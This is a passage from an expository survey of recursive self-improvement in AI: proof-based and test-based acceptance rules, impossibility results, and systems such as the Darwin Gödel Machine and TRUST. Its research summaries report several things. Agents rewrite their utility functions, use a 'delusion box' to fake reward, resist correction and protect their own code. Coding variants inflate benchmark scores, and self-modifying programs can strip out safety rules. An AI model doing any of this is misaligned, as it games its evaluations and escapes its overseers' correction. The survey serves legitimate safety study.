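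Even an AI that needs proofs may not need to prove its own proof system sound. Programmers prove useful facts about programs with checkers that stay the same. A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 post about research on tiling, suggests designing AI with a "fixed meta level" and letting only the rest become more powerful. The sorting program described earlier could keep improving its sorting indefinitely with the same timer and correctness check. The obstacle remains for designs that also replace the checker, as the Gödel machine may.

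### Löb-safe logics

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief have a similar problem. Löb's theorem applies to an agent's beliefs if the agent can form sentences about them, believes everything the logic proves, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it believes each of them. Most standard logics meet these conditions and also require beliefs to be consistent or knowledge to be true, which leads to a contradiction.

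Ahrenbach's two new logics drop the third condition, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. This is plausible for people, but it is hard to see how dropping the condition would help a program that acts on proofs, because such a program can always check a proof it has found and so prove that it has found one.

The new logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they also keep the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, and their rules for knowledge still lead to a contradiction when a sentence refers to itself. If the agent knew the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", the sentence would be true, so the agent would not know it. This argument proves the sentence within the logic, and by another rule the agent knows whatever the logic proves. Philosophers call this contradiction the knower paradox, and it dates from 1960.

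### Tiling without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change what that self will do.

The earlier example of the driver and the traffic report shows how trust in a successor can work without a proof of soundness. If the report is free, choosing a route after reading it saves 3 minutes on average compared with committing to route A now. The driver has no reason to take the decision away from their later self, who has the same goal and more information.

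An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the environment rewards the agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks.

Another assumption rules out coordination failures. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice. Someone erases its memory in between but tells it which try it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too. It would then be better off rewriting itself to choose green both times.

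The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They consider this assumption too strong and hope to replace it by building on logical induction, but they have not yet found a satisfactory way to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory.

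These results concern an agent that chooses to remain unchanged. A self-improving program must also recognize changes worth making, such as a faster way of reasoning, and the theorems don't cover such changes.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make errors in judging its later choices. If it misjudges them by a small amount, its preference for modifying itself is at most about that amount. Under further assumptions, the average error approaches zero as the agent learns. But a small average error doesn't rule out an early disaster. If the error is 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and zero afterward, the average after 10,000 rounds is only 0.01, even though the agent may have ruined itself in round 10.

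Other papers from 2026 limit what the agent has to trust. The design in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires the agent to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period. Because of a related undecidability result, *The Self-Improvement Problem* proposes similar limits on evaluating changes.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system that resembles 3-Lisp's tower of interpreters, except that every change needs a proof. In one example, a program changes its interpreter so that a number can be used as a function that multiplies by that number, and (2 3 4) then gives 24. The system accepts the change because the program can prove that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer.

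A level's rule for accepting changes can also change, but only with the approval of the level above. The program that checks the proofs stays outside the tower, so the system never has to prove that its own checker is sound. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection, including sequences like theories 0 to 7, among the open questions.

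## Mathematical limits on self-improving programs

Löb's theorem limits programs that rely on proofs. Other theorems apply to every design, including those that test changes instead of proving them. None of these theorems shows that self-improvement must fail, though people sometimes cite them to argue that it must.

### Rice, Kleene and Blum

Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as whether it sorts every list correctly. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can examine the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has the property. A self-improving program's rule for accepting changes therefore can't both always reach a decision and correctly classify every possible change by its effect on behavior.

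The theorem does not apply directly to speed, because programs that compute the same thing can run at different speeds, as quicksort and insertion sort do. But a faster sorting routine is an improvement only if it still sorts, and no method can determine that for every routine.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any computable transformation *f* of program texts, some program *e* computes the same function as its transformed version *f*(*e*). For example, if *f* turns any text into a program that prints that text, then *e* prints its own text. The theorem implies that a program can compute with its own complete text, so self-reference is no obstacle to self-improvement.

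Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For some of these, whenever one program takes a million steps, another takes fewer than 20, and a third improves on the second to a similar degree. Each improvement holds on all but finitely many inputs. A self-improving program working on such a problem would never reach a best version. But Blum constructed these problems to prove the theorem, and the exceptions could include every input anyone will ever use. In 1971 he also proved that no general method leads from a program to one that is much faster on nearly all inputs.

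### A candidate that defeats its judge

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, applies Kleene's theorem to acceptance rules. A judge is a program that reads the current program and a candidate replacement, and always stops with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Moser and colleagues prove that no judge can be both sound and complete.

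Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate does the following:

1. It runs the judge on the current program and the candidate's own text, which it can obtain by Kleene's theorem.
2. If the judge accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the judge rejects, it outputs 1.

If the judge accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the judge is not sound. If the judge rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the judge is not complete. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

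Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a specific candidate that defeats the judge, and they extend the proof to an easier task. In this task, a search program has to find just one improvement on a list, if there is one, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the code that produced the list. The list contains one new candidate and endless copies of the current program. The candidate outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 otherwise, so the search program either picks a worthless candidate or misses the only good one.

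The result also applies to a judge that flips coins. Suppose the judge errs at most a third of the time on any candidate. Since it always stops, another program can run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and adopt the more common verdict. That program would be a sound and complete judge without any randomness, which is impossible.

Hiding the judge's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden judge's verdicts from its past ones. The theorems don't cover a judge that consults a person, though that person can also make mistakes.

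### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the judge limits how long it tests each program and how many candidates it considers. For example, a judge might consider 100 candidates and allow one second to generate each and one second to test it. It can run them all in a few minutes and pick one that scores higher than the current program, if any does. The candidate that defeated the unlimited judge now runs out of time and scores 0, because it would have to run the whole selection procedure within its own one-second test.

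Tests in which an agent interacts with an environment need further restrictions, such as a finite number of possible actions and observations. If scores can be arbitrary real numbers, a judge may not be able to determine whether two scores are exactly equal. The judge can still accept a candidate when approximate scores show that the candidate is better by some minimum margin.

When tests have a time limit, the judge's guarantee covers only the score it can measure. Moser and colleagues describe a series of changes that each raise this score but lower true performance. Suppose a program solves six tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them. Each change makes it solve one task instantly and give up on another.

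| Changes accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Nothing in this example tries to deceive the judge. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, although a program could also lose correct answers that take longer than the new limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such losses can grow when the proposer adapts to the retest schedule.

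### What a cautious judge can still accept

A judge can be incomplete and reject whatever it can't settle, as the Gödel machine does when it has no proof. Moser and colleagues show that any judge that relies on a fixed, sound proof system will miss infinitely many improvements. In their example, a program may score 0 because it never stops, and no such system can prove this for every program that never stops.

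A self-improving program can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept infinitely many others. Suppose a program stores factors of numbers in a table so that it can look them up instantly. The proposer suggests 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, and the judge multiplies them and accepts the entry. If the judge accepts only changes of this kind, it rejects every better method of factoring, but the table can keep gaining correct entries as long as there is memory. This is a poor way to improve at factoring, and a judge that could also check proofs about factoring methods would allow much more improvement.

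In practice, progress depends on how many useful changes a judge can recognize and how much computation it needs to do so. The impossibility theorem doesn't establish either, since it shows only that each judge fails on some candidate, possibly one that no proposer would ever suggest.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring give a similar worst case for agents whose code is part of their environment. For any agent, some environment gives that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum. No agent can therefore be best in every environment, but this is no reason to expect a real environment to single out one agent's code.

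In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on a program certifying its own general intelligence. This goes too far, because Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that answers correctly for every program. It may still be possible to prove the property for a particular program. A self-improving program also needs only good grounds for thinking that a change makes it better, not a certificate of general intelligence.

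### Limits on growth

Another argument uses algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without outside information or an outside test of fitness. He argued that a program can't produce another of greater algorithmic complexity.

More precisely, the complexity can rise, but extremely slowly. Suppose a 10,000-bit program replaces itself a million times without input or randomness. Anyone can reproduce the last version from the first version and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. The last version's complexity is therefore at most about 10,020 bits, plus a fixed overhead for the instructions. A billion replacements would raise the limit by only ten bits. Mahoney published a logarithmic limit of this kind in 2010.

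The limit on algorithmic complexity is correct, but it does not restrict what a program can do. *Complexity and Intelligence* warns that "complexity" suggests a huge machine with countless gears, which is not its mathematical meaning. Given enough time, a short program could play perfect checkers by searching every line of play to the end. If it stored the best move for every position, it could then play perfectly without searching again. The enormous table would have low algorithmic complexity because a short program can generate it. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes the same point about speed. A machine may already be able to simulate its successor, but the successor can run much faster than the simulation.

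The limit also applies only to closed systems. A robot whose camera supplies a million bits per second can take in more information in a moment than a closed program could gain in any feasible number of rewrites.

Jiří Wiedermann argued in 2012 that superintelligence would require solving problems beyond a certain level of uncomputability, and that even exponential growth in computing power could not make this possible. His conclusion depends on defining superintelligence this way. Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to surpass people at intellectual work, and nothing in computability theory rules that out.

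In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) takes a more optimistic approach, defining a class of systems in which each program creates new software that should be better at creating software. In simulations of a restricted version, the running time grew with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. Going from a million possible programs to a trillion would then only double the running time, whereas the time needed to try them one by one would grow a millionfold.

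A search can be this fast only if each test gives information about many programs. If one program in a million works and the rest fail in the same way, even the best search needs about 500,000 tries on average. Wang's result shows that efficient self-improvement is possible in a suitable setting. The returns to self-improvement depend on how often real programming problems provide such a setting, which the result doesn't establish.

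### When an agent would change its goals

A program that can change its goal could give itself an easier one. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

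Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest value. Suppose the agent expects to win six of its next ten games, at one point each. After the change it would have no reason to play well, and would win none. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future:

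| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change affects its play | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident. The realistic agent refuses, and Everitt and colleagues prove that any changes it does make leave its actions just as good when judged by its original goal. Yudkowsky had relied on the same reasoning for his seed AI.

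A realistic agent also resists correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. It may stop itself from exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best action and knows what each change will do. Without these assumptions, small losses can accumulate. If every rewrite accidentally lowers performance by 1 percent, about 37 percent of the original performance is left after 100 rewrites.

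An agent that keeps the same goal can still falsify the evidence that it is achieving that goal. In 2011 Orseau and Ring published two papers on agents that can alter themselves or their inputs. One of them, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite what it observes. An agent that maximizes reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

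An agent that seeks a particular observation or tries to predict its observations correctly will also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge will generally avoid it, because it learns nothing about the world from data it has made up. Ring and Orseau note that the proof requirement would not prevent a Gödel machine from using the box, since the change does bring more reward.

In a simple case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent that maximizes reward behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. It can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it only needs to protect its code.

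An agent may also have reason to disable itself. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can get a higher reward than it could any other way by making itself unable to do anything except a default action. A utility maximizer accepts the offer, but if it is wrong about the offer, it loses nearly everything and can't undo the change.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for self-improvement modeled on von Neumann's threshold for self-reproduction. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with a working body, a description of the whole body, and an interpreter that can use the description to simulate and change the body. Such programs exist by Kleene's theorem.

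A program with this structure can provably reach every possible program text through a finite series of changes. It goes through all texts in order, storing each as data and accepting every change, until it comes to the one it needs, and then turns into that program. A program that does this will eventually produce an excellent chess program, but also every bad one of the same length. The theorem therefore does not show that the program would improve.

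Zhang and colleagues also prove that a self-contained program needs the structure to be able to make any chosen edit to itself. But a program can improve repeatedly without being able to make every edit. The sorting program, for example, never needs to change its timer. "Self-contained" also means that nothing outside the program supplies its code, whereas an ordinary program can read its own source file. Zhang and colleagues recognize this exception but count it as dependence on outside support. That seems a weak reason to place a threshold there, since every program depends on a computer to run it.

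For a version that requires proofs, they carry over Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which still needs sound axioms and not just consistent ones.

Their most useful result is that if a program can rewrite all of its code, no safety rule in that code is permanently protected, because some series of changes removes it. A rule that must never change has to be enforced from outside, by hardware or by people. Lenat had done something similar when he put part of Eurisko where its heuristics couldn't modify it. The theorem doesn't show that a program would remove the rule, and a realistic agent whose goals favor the rule would keep it.

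Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. They point out that attempts at self-correction often stop helping after a few rounds. This fits their conjecture, but diminishing returns or a lack of reliable feedback would produce the same pattern. They have no numerical measure of the threshold and leave open whether crossing it would be sudden or gradual. To test the conjecture, researchers could compare systems that differ only in how completely they can describe and simulate themselves, and measure how long each keeps improving.

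## Accepting changes by proof or by test

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no judge can accept every improvement and reject everything else, so the designer of a self-improving program must choose which mistakes to risk. A program that requires proofs will reject many good changes, and one that relies on tests will accept some bad ones. Schmidhuber designed one program of each kind. The success-story algorithm keeps a change if enough reward follows it, while the Gödel machine makes a change only after proving a target theorem.

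### The case for each

If a program's axioms are sound, it can make a billion proved changes, and the last will be as certain as the first. A change accepted on a test always carries some risk, and over many changes the risks add up.

A proof can also cover inputs that a test would miss. Suppose a new sorting routine fails on one list in a million. A test on a million random lists has a 37 percent chance of missing the fault, and it would take about three million lists to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. A proof also comes before the change runs, which matters if a bad change could do lasting damage while being tested.

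Schmidhuber argues in *Goedel Machines* that the target theorem gives the machine a principled way to balance exploring new possibilities against using what it already knows, because the theorem takes the value of further search into account. An ordinary test score does not include that value.

One argument for testing is that a proof is only as reliable as its axioms. In the earlier example of a false axiom about division, timing the rewrite once would have exposed the mistake.

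Testing a change also doesn't require a theory of why it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. An extra tool for running tests should help such an agent, but may hinder it if the tool was designed for a different setup. The effect depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it.

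### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, as the Gödel machine would, but uses scores on coding benchmarks in place of proofs. It starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier variants. A high score makes a variant more likely to be picked, and having many offspring already makes it less likely, but every variant keeps some chance.
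2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code to make a new variant.
3. The new variant tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and goes on to harder testing.

A variant can therefore stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it. For example, the agent began replacing a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a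 task and picking the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The team also ran versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best variant so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working variant | 23.0% | 14.0% |

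Removing the archive did the most harm, because one bad change then held back everything after it. In the full SWE-bench run, the lineage of the best agent twice included a variant that scored lower than its parent. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended that lineage, much as hill-climbing would have rejected the harmful mutation that preceded EQU in Avida.

In one version, the original agent writes every change, which tests whether self-improvement is recursive. This version scored 11 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench, so letting improved agents write the later changes evidently helped. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that random variation between runs doesn't explain gaps of this size.

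Some variants raised their score without doing the task any better.

### Luck among 80 variants

Choosing the highest score makes progress look larger than it is. Suppose 80 variants are equally good, and each has an even chance of solving any of 200 tasks. A variant will solve 100 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1 tasks, or 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.43 standard deviations, or 8.6 points, above the mean. The best variant will therefore seem to solve nearly 59 percent of tasks, but it will solve only 50 percent of new ones.

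Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyse a program that tests useless changes one at a time and adopts any that scores higher than the current version. By their formula, it will adopt about four out of 80 such changes, or six or seven out of 1,000, so its records will look like steady progress. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. If the same tasks are easy for every variant, the scores move together and the false gain is smaller.

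The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench is much too large for this kind of luck, but luck probably inflated its result on Polyglot. The original agent scored 14.0 percent on the 50 search tasks and 14.2 percent on the whole benchmark. The best variant scored 38.0 percent on the search tasks but only 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The best evidence of real improvement is that the agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which had played no part in selecting it.

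Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems that their designers describe as recursively self-improving. Only 17 used an acceptance rule that allows for noise, and none of 20 established works on self-improvement did.

New tasks do not help if the grader is biased. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own grader accepted more and more of the model's answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. A second grader with the same bias would have confirmed the false gain. They also cite a study in which a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for.

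### When a good score predicts poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that a variant can be good at solving tasks and bad at producing better variants, so even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. They compared the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses for each variant with the best score among that variant's descendants. The correlation was only 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

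Their machine judges a variant by pooling its results with those of all its descendants. Suppose variant A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its two descendants solve 8 and 10. Variant B solves only 9, but its two descendants solve 13 and 14. A scores higher on its own, but the pooled scores are 30 out of 60 for A and 36 out of 60 for B, so the machine is more likely to continue from B. Pooling raised the correlations to 0.778 and 0.626. Pooling can't help judge a new variant, because it has no descendants yet.

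The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent and ran the same number of tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32. The two-task difference could easily be luck, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, its score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, and on unseen tasks from a related benchmark it rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent.

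Wang and colleagues also prove that a machine could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew how good each variant's best descendant would be on average. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that only the final agent's quality matters, and that the machine can repeat any test. These assumptions remove much of the original problem's difficulty. Still, the result suggests that a test would need to measure the average quality of a variant's best descendant to replace the target theorem, and a variant's own score is a poor substitute for that measure.

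### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues introduced the Statistical Gödel Machine in October 2025 to limit how often a self-improving program accepts a useless change by chance. The machine can use any method to find a promising candidate. It then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on newly drawn tasks, so lucky results in the first round don't affect the comparison.

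New tasks are not enough by themselves, because a long series of tests will eventually produce a false result. If a program tests 80 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about four will pass. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore spreads a total risk of, say, 5 percent over all the tests it will ever run. One way is to allow test number *k* a risk of

5% × 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)),

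which gives 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. However many tests the machine runs, these never add up to more than 5 percent. That is then the most the probability can be that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement.

The guarantee assumes that the new tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and that the goal stays the same. The program also must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used, so these belong to the fixed core.

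Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a program that classifies photographs. The first candidate used a lower learning rate. In 25,000 random draws, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the old version was right 954 times, so the machine adopted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but in the new draws only it was right 401 times and only the current version was right 405 times, so the machine rejected it.

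Such confidence takes a lot of data. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 9,500 comparisons are enough for a 90 percent chance of accepting a first candidate that is 5 points better. The figure rises to 14,700 for the tenth candidate, and halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of comparisons. More efficient tests can use fewer comparisons, but the Darwin Gödel Machine never used more than 200 SWE-bench tasks to judge a variant.

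A machine with a fixed amount of data per test will also eventually stop accepting changes. Suppose each test has ten tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. If the versions are equally good, the new one will win all ten about once in 1,024 tries. From the seventh test on, the allowed risk is below 1 in 1,024, so even a perfect result is not enough. A program that accepts proofs doesn't have this problem, since earlier proofs don't make a later one less convincing.

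It is unclear whether the strict limit is worth its drawbacks. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, 76.5 percent of runs accepted at least one useless or harmful change after a quick test on eight tasks. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes in 2,000 runs, but it used about nine times the resources. An ordinary test with a 5 percent risk of error each time also accepted none, and it used fewer resources than the machine. In other simulations, the strict limit prevented more errors, but nearly all of these errors involved accepting changes that made no difference. The machine also ended up with worse programs because it rejected more good changes.

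### TRUST

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the share of bad changes among those accepted instead of trying to prevent them all. Their method, TRUST, controls the false evolution rate, which is the expected proportion of accepted updates that make the program worse by more than a set tolerance. In their experiments, they allowed a rate of 30 percent and a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

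TRUST measures the evidence for an update as the stake of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets on each task that the loss from the update is smaller than the tolerance. TRUST accepts the update when the stake reaches a threshold. If the update is unacceptable, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches a threshold of 100, for example, is at most 1 percent.

The threshold falls as TRUST accepts more updates, because one more mistake then has less effect on the share of accepted updates that are mistakes. With a budget of 30 percent over 30 rounds, the first update must reach a stake of about 100. After four acceptances, a stake of about 20 is enough. A language model can also lower the threshold for updates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model judges them badly, because the total budget stays the same.

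TRUST reuses its test tasks, and whatever proposes the updates learns from earlier results, so later updates may suit those particular tasks. The main assumption is that TRUST makes enough allowance for this effect. With the setting that Gao and colleagues chose, an update that is really 10 points worse must still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on the reused tasks. They have no way to determine the right allowance from data.

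They tested TRUST on two language models and three sets of tasks, changing the prompts, memory and workflow around each model. The comparison included a greedy rule that accepts any higher score, and PACE, which limits the risk of each update separately. The table averages the results over all six combinations:

| Acceptance rule | Gain in points | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improvements accepted |
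|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The fall from 45.59 to 2.78 percent is impressive. These figures count every accepted update that failed to help, which is a stricter measure than the one in the guarantee. The guarantee alone would give weak protection, because it would allow nearly a third of accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more.

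Yet TRUST's final gain was only 1.2 points higher than the greedy rule's, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. The greedy rule accepted far more bad updates but also far more good ones. So a greedy rule may be adequate when bad updates are small and later updates can make up for them, but it would be a poor choice for a program that could make a disastrous change.

The Statistical Gödel Machine hardly changed anything in this comparison. This is roughly what one would expect, because it needs a lot of data and only 200 test tasks were available.

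| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The parent variant | Ability to edit code, then more offspring for higher scores | Language model, benchmarks, archive rules |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The parent variant | More offspring for higher pooled scores | Language model, benchmarks, search rules |
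| Statistical Gödel Machine | A model, its training procedure or its code | Any method | Strong evidence of improvement on new tasks | Evaluator, test data, record of risk |
| TRUST | Prompts, memory and workflow | A fixed proposer | Evidence that any loss is within the tolerance | Language model, tests, error budget |

### Finding a proof and stating the theorem

Zhang and colleagues gave up on proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Part of the difficulty was the labor that proofs require. In the 2000s, it took about 20 person-years to prove that seL4, a small operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, met its specification.

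The difficulty of finding proofs has shrunk. In 2026, AI systems found computer-checked proofs of major mathematical results. A Gödel machine could use such a system to suggest proofs instead of searching almost blindly. The system wouldn't have to be reliable, because a simple checker can verify every step.

Even with better proof search, someone still has to state the theorem to be proved. *The Self-Improvement Problem* comes with a version of its main proofs written for the proof checker Lean. Its simplest theorem has a goal that can be stated in one line, which is to output 1 when the input is 0. A coding agent's goal might instead be to fix the bugs that people will report next year. To prove that a new editing tool serves this goal, the agent would need axioms about the bugs, the people and the way a huge neural network responds to the tool. Nobody has written down such axioms, whereas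 mathematicians have agreed axioms to start from.

A benchmark run comes close to proving a narrow claim. If an agent always behaves the same way, running it on 200 tasks establishes exactly how many of them it solves. Any conclusion about other tasks depends on an assumption about where those tasks come from. The Statistical Gödel Machine states this assumption explicitly, and a designer could give it to a Gödel machine as an axiom about probabilities. The machine could then prove that a change is probably an improvement on tasks of the same kind. If the tasks later become different, the axiom is false and the proof gives little reason to expect an improvement.

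### Proving part of a change

A program can also prove the properties of a change that are easy to state, and test the rest. For a new sorting routine, the program can prove that the output is always in order and contains the same items as the input, then time the routine to see whether it is faster than the old one. Amin's tower of interpreters already requires a proof that a change breaks nothing, though this does not show that the change is useful.

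There is good evidence that such proofs catch errors that testing misses. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah reported on a large test of C compilers, using randomly generated programs, that found bugs in every compiler. One was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. All of the bugs found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

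For a coding agent, a proof could establish that a new editing tool changes only the lines it is told to change and can't reach the code that scores the benchmark. Testing would still have to show whether the agent fixes more bugs with the tool.

The designer can still give the program the wrong requirement to prove. If a sorting routine only has to produce output that is in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and will also be the fastest in the timing test.

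## Early ideas in systems built on language models

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name and aim from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and its designers cite him. Some other recent systems resemble an early design but have no documented connection to it. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because any self-improving program needs a way to propose changes and a way to choose among them.

### Program search with an automatic test

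Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, with language models proposing the changes. They present it as an extension of genetic programming, so this is documented descent. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others that did well.
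2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model for edits. Each edit gives an exact piece of code to find and the code to put in its place.
3. It applies the edits, runs the new program, and stores it with its score.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary way takes 64. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels handles 4-by-4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer multiplications and worked for ordinary numbers.

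AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than editing a method directly. It started with a standard program that searches by gradient descent, and 15 rounds of changes made it much better at searching. The scoring function ran each search program and counted the multiplications in the best method that program found. It also rounded the numbers in that method to whole or half numbers, so that a method that was only approximately right would not pass. As in Levin's universal search, checking an answer was easier than finding one.

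### Why a language model's edits work

Friedberg's random edits did worse than chance, partly because instructions in a program depend on one another. Lines in AlphaEvolve's improved search program depend on one another in the same way. One new line uses a setting called weight decay, and another, much further down the file, defines the values it can take. Neither line works alone, because the first would refer to a setting that doesn't exist and the second would have no effect.

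Some improvements need two new lines of code, such as one that defines a setting and one that uses it, and neither line raises the score alone. A random editor with a one-in-a-million chance of writing each line would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing both. A language model can write them together because it has learned from a great deal of code that follows this pattern. Yudkowsky had expected this advantage from a designer who could plan several changes that are useless separately.

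The language model in AlphaEvolve doesn't have to be reliable, because the scoring function filters out its bad suggestions. The system also relies on its database of earlier results. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time instead of letting it build on those results.

Minsky's problem of flat-topped hills remains. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a follow-up study of 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score rises smoothly as solutions improve, and sometimes struggles when it doesn't. A better proposer suggests more useful changes, but the search still needs a score that distinguishes promising programs from useless ones.

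### The model as a learned prior

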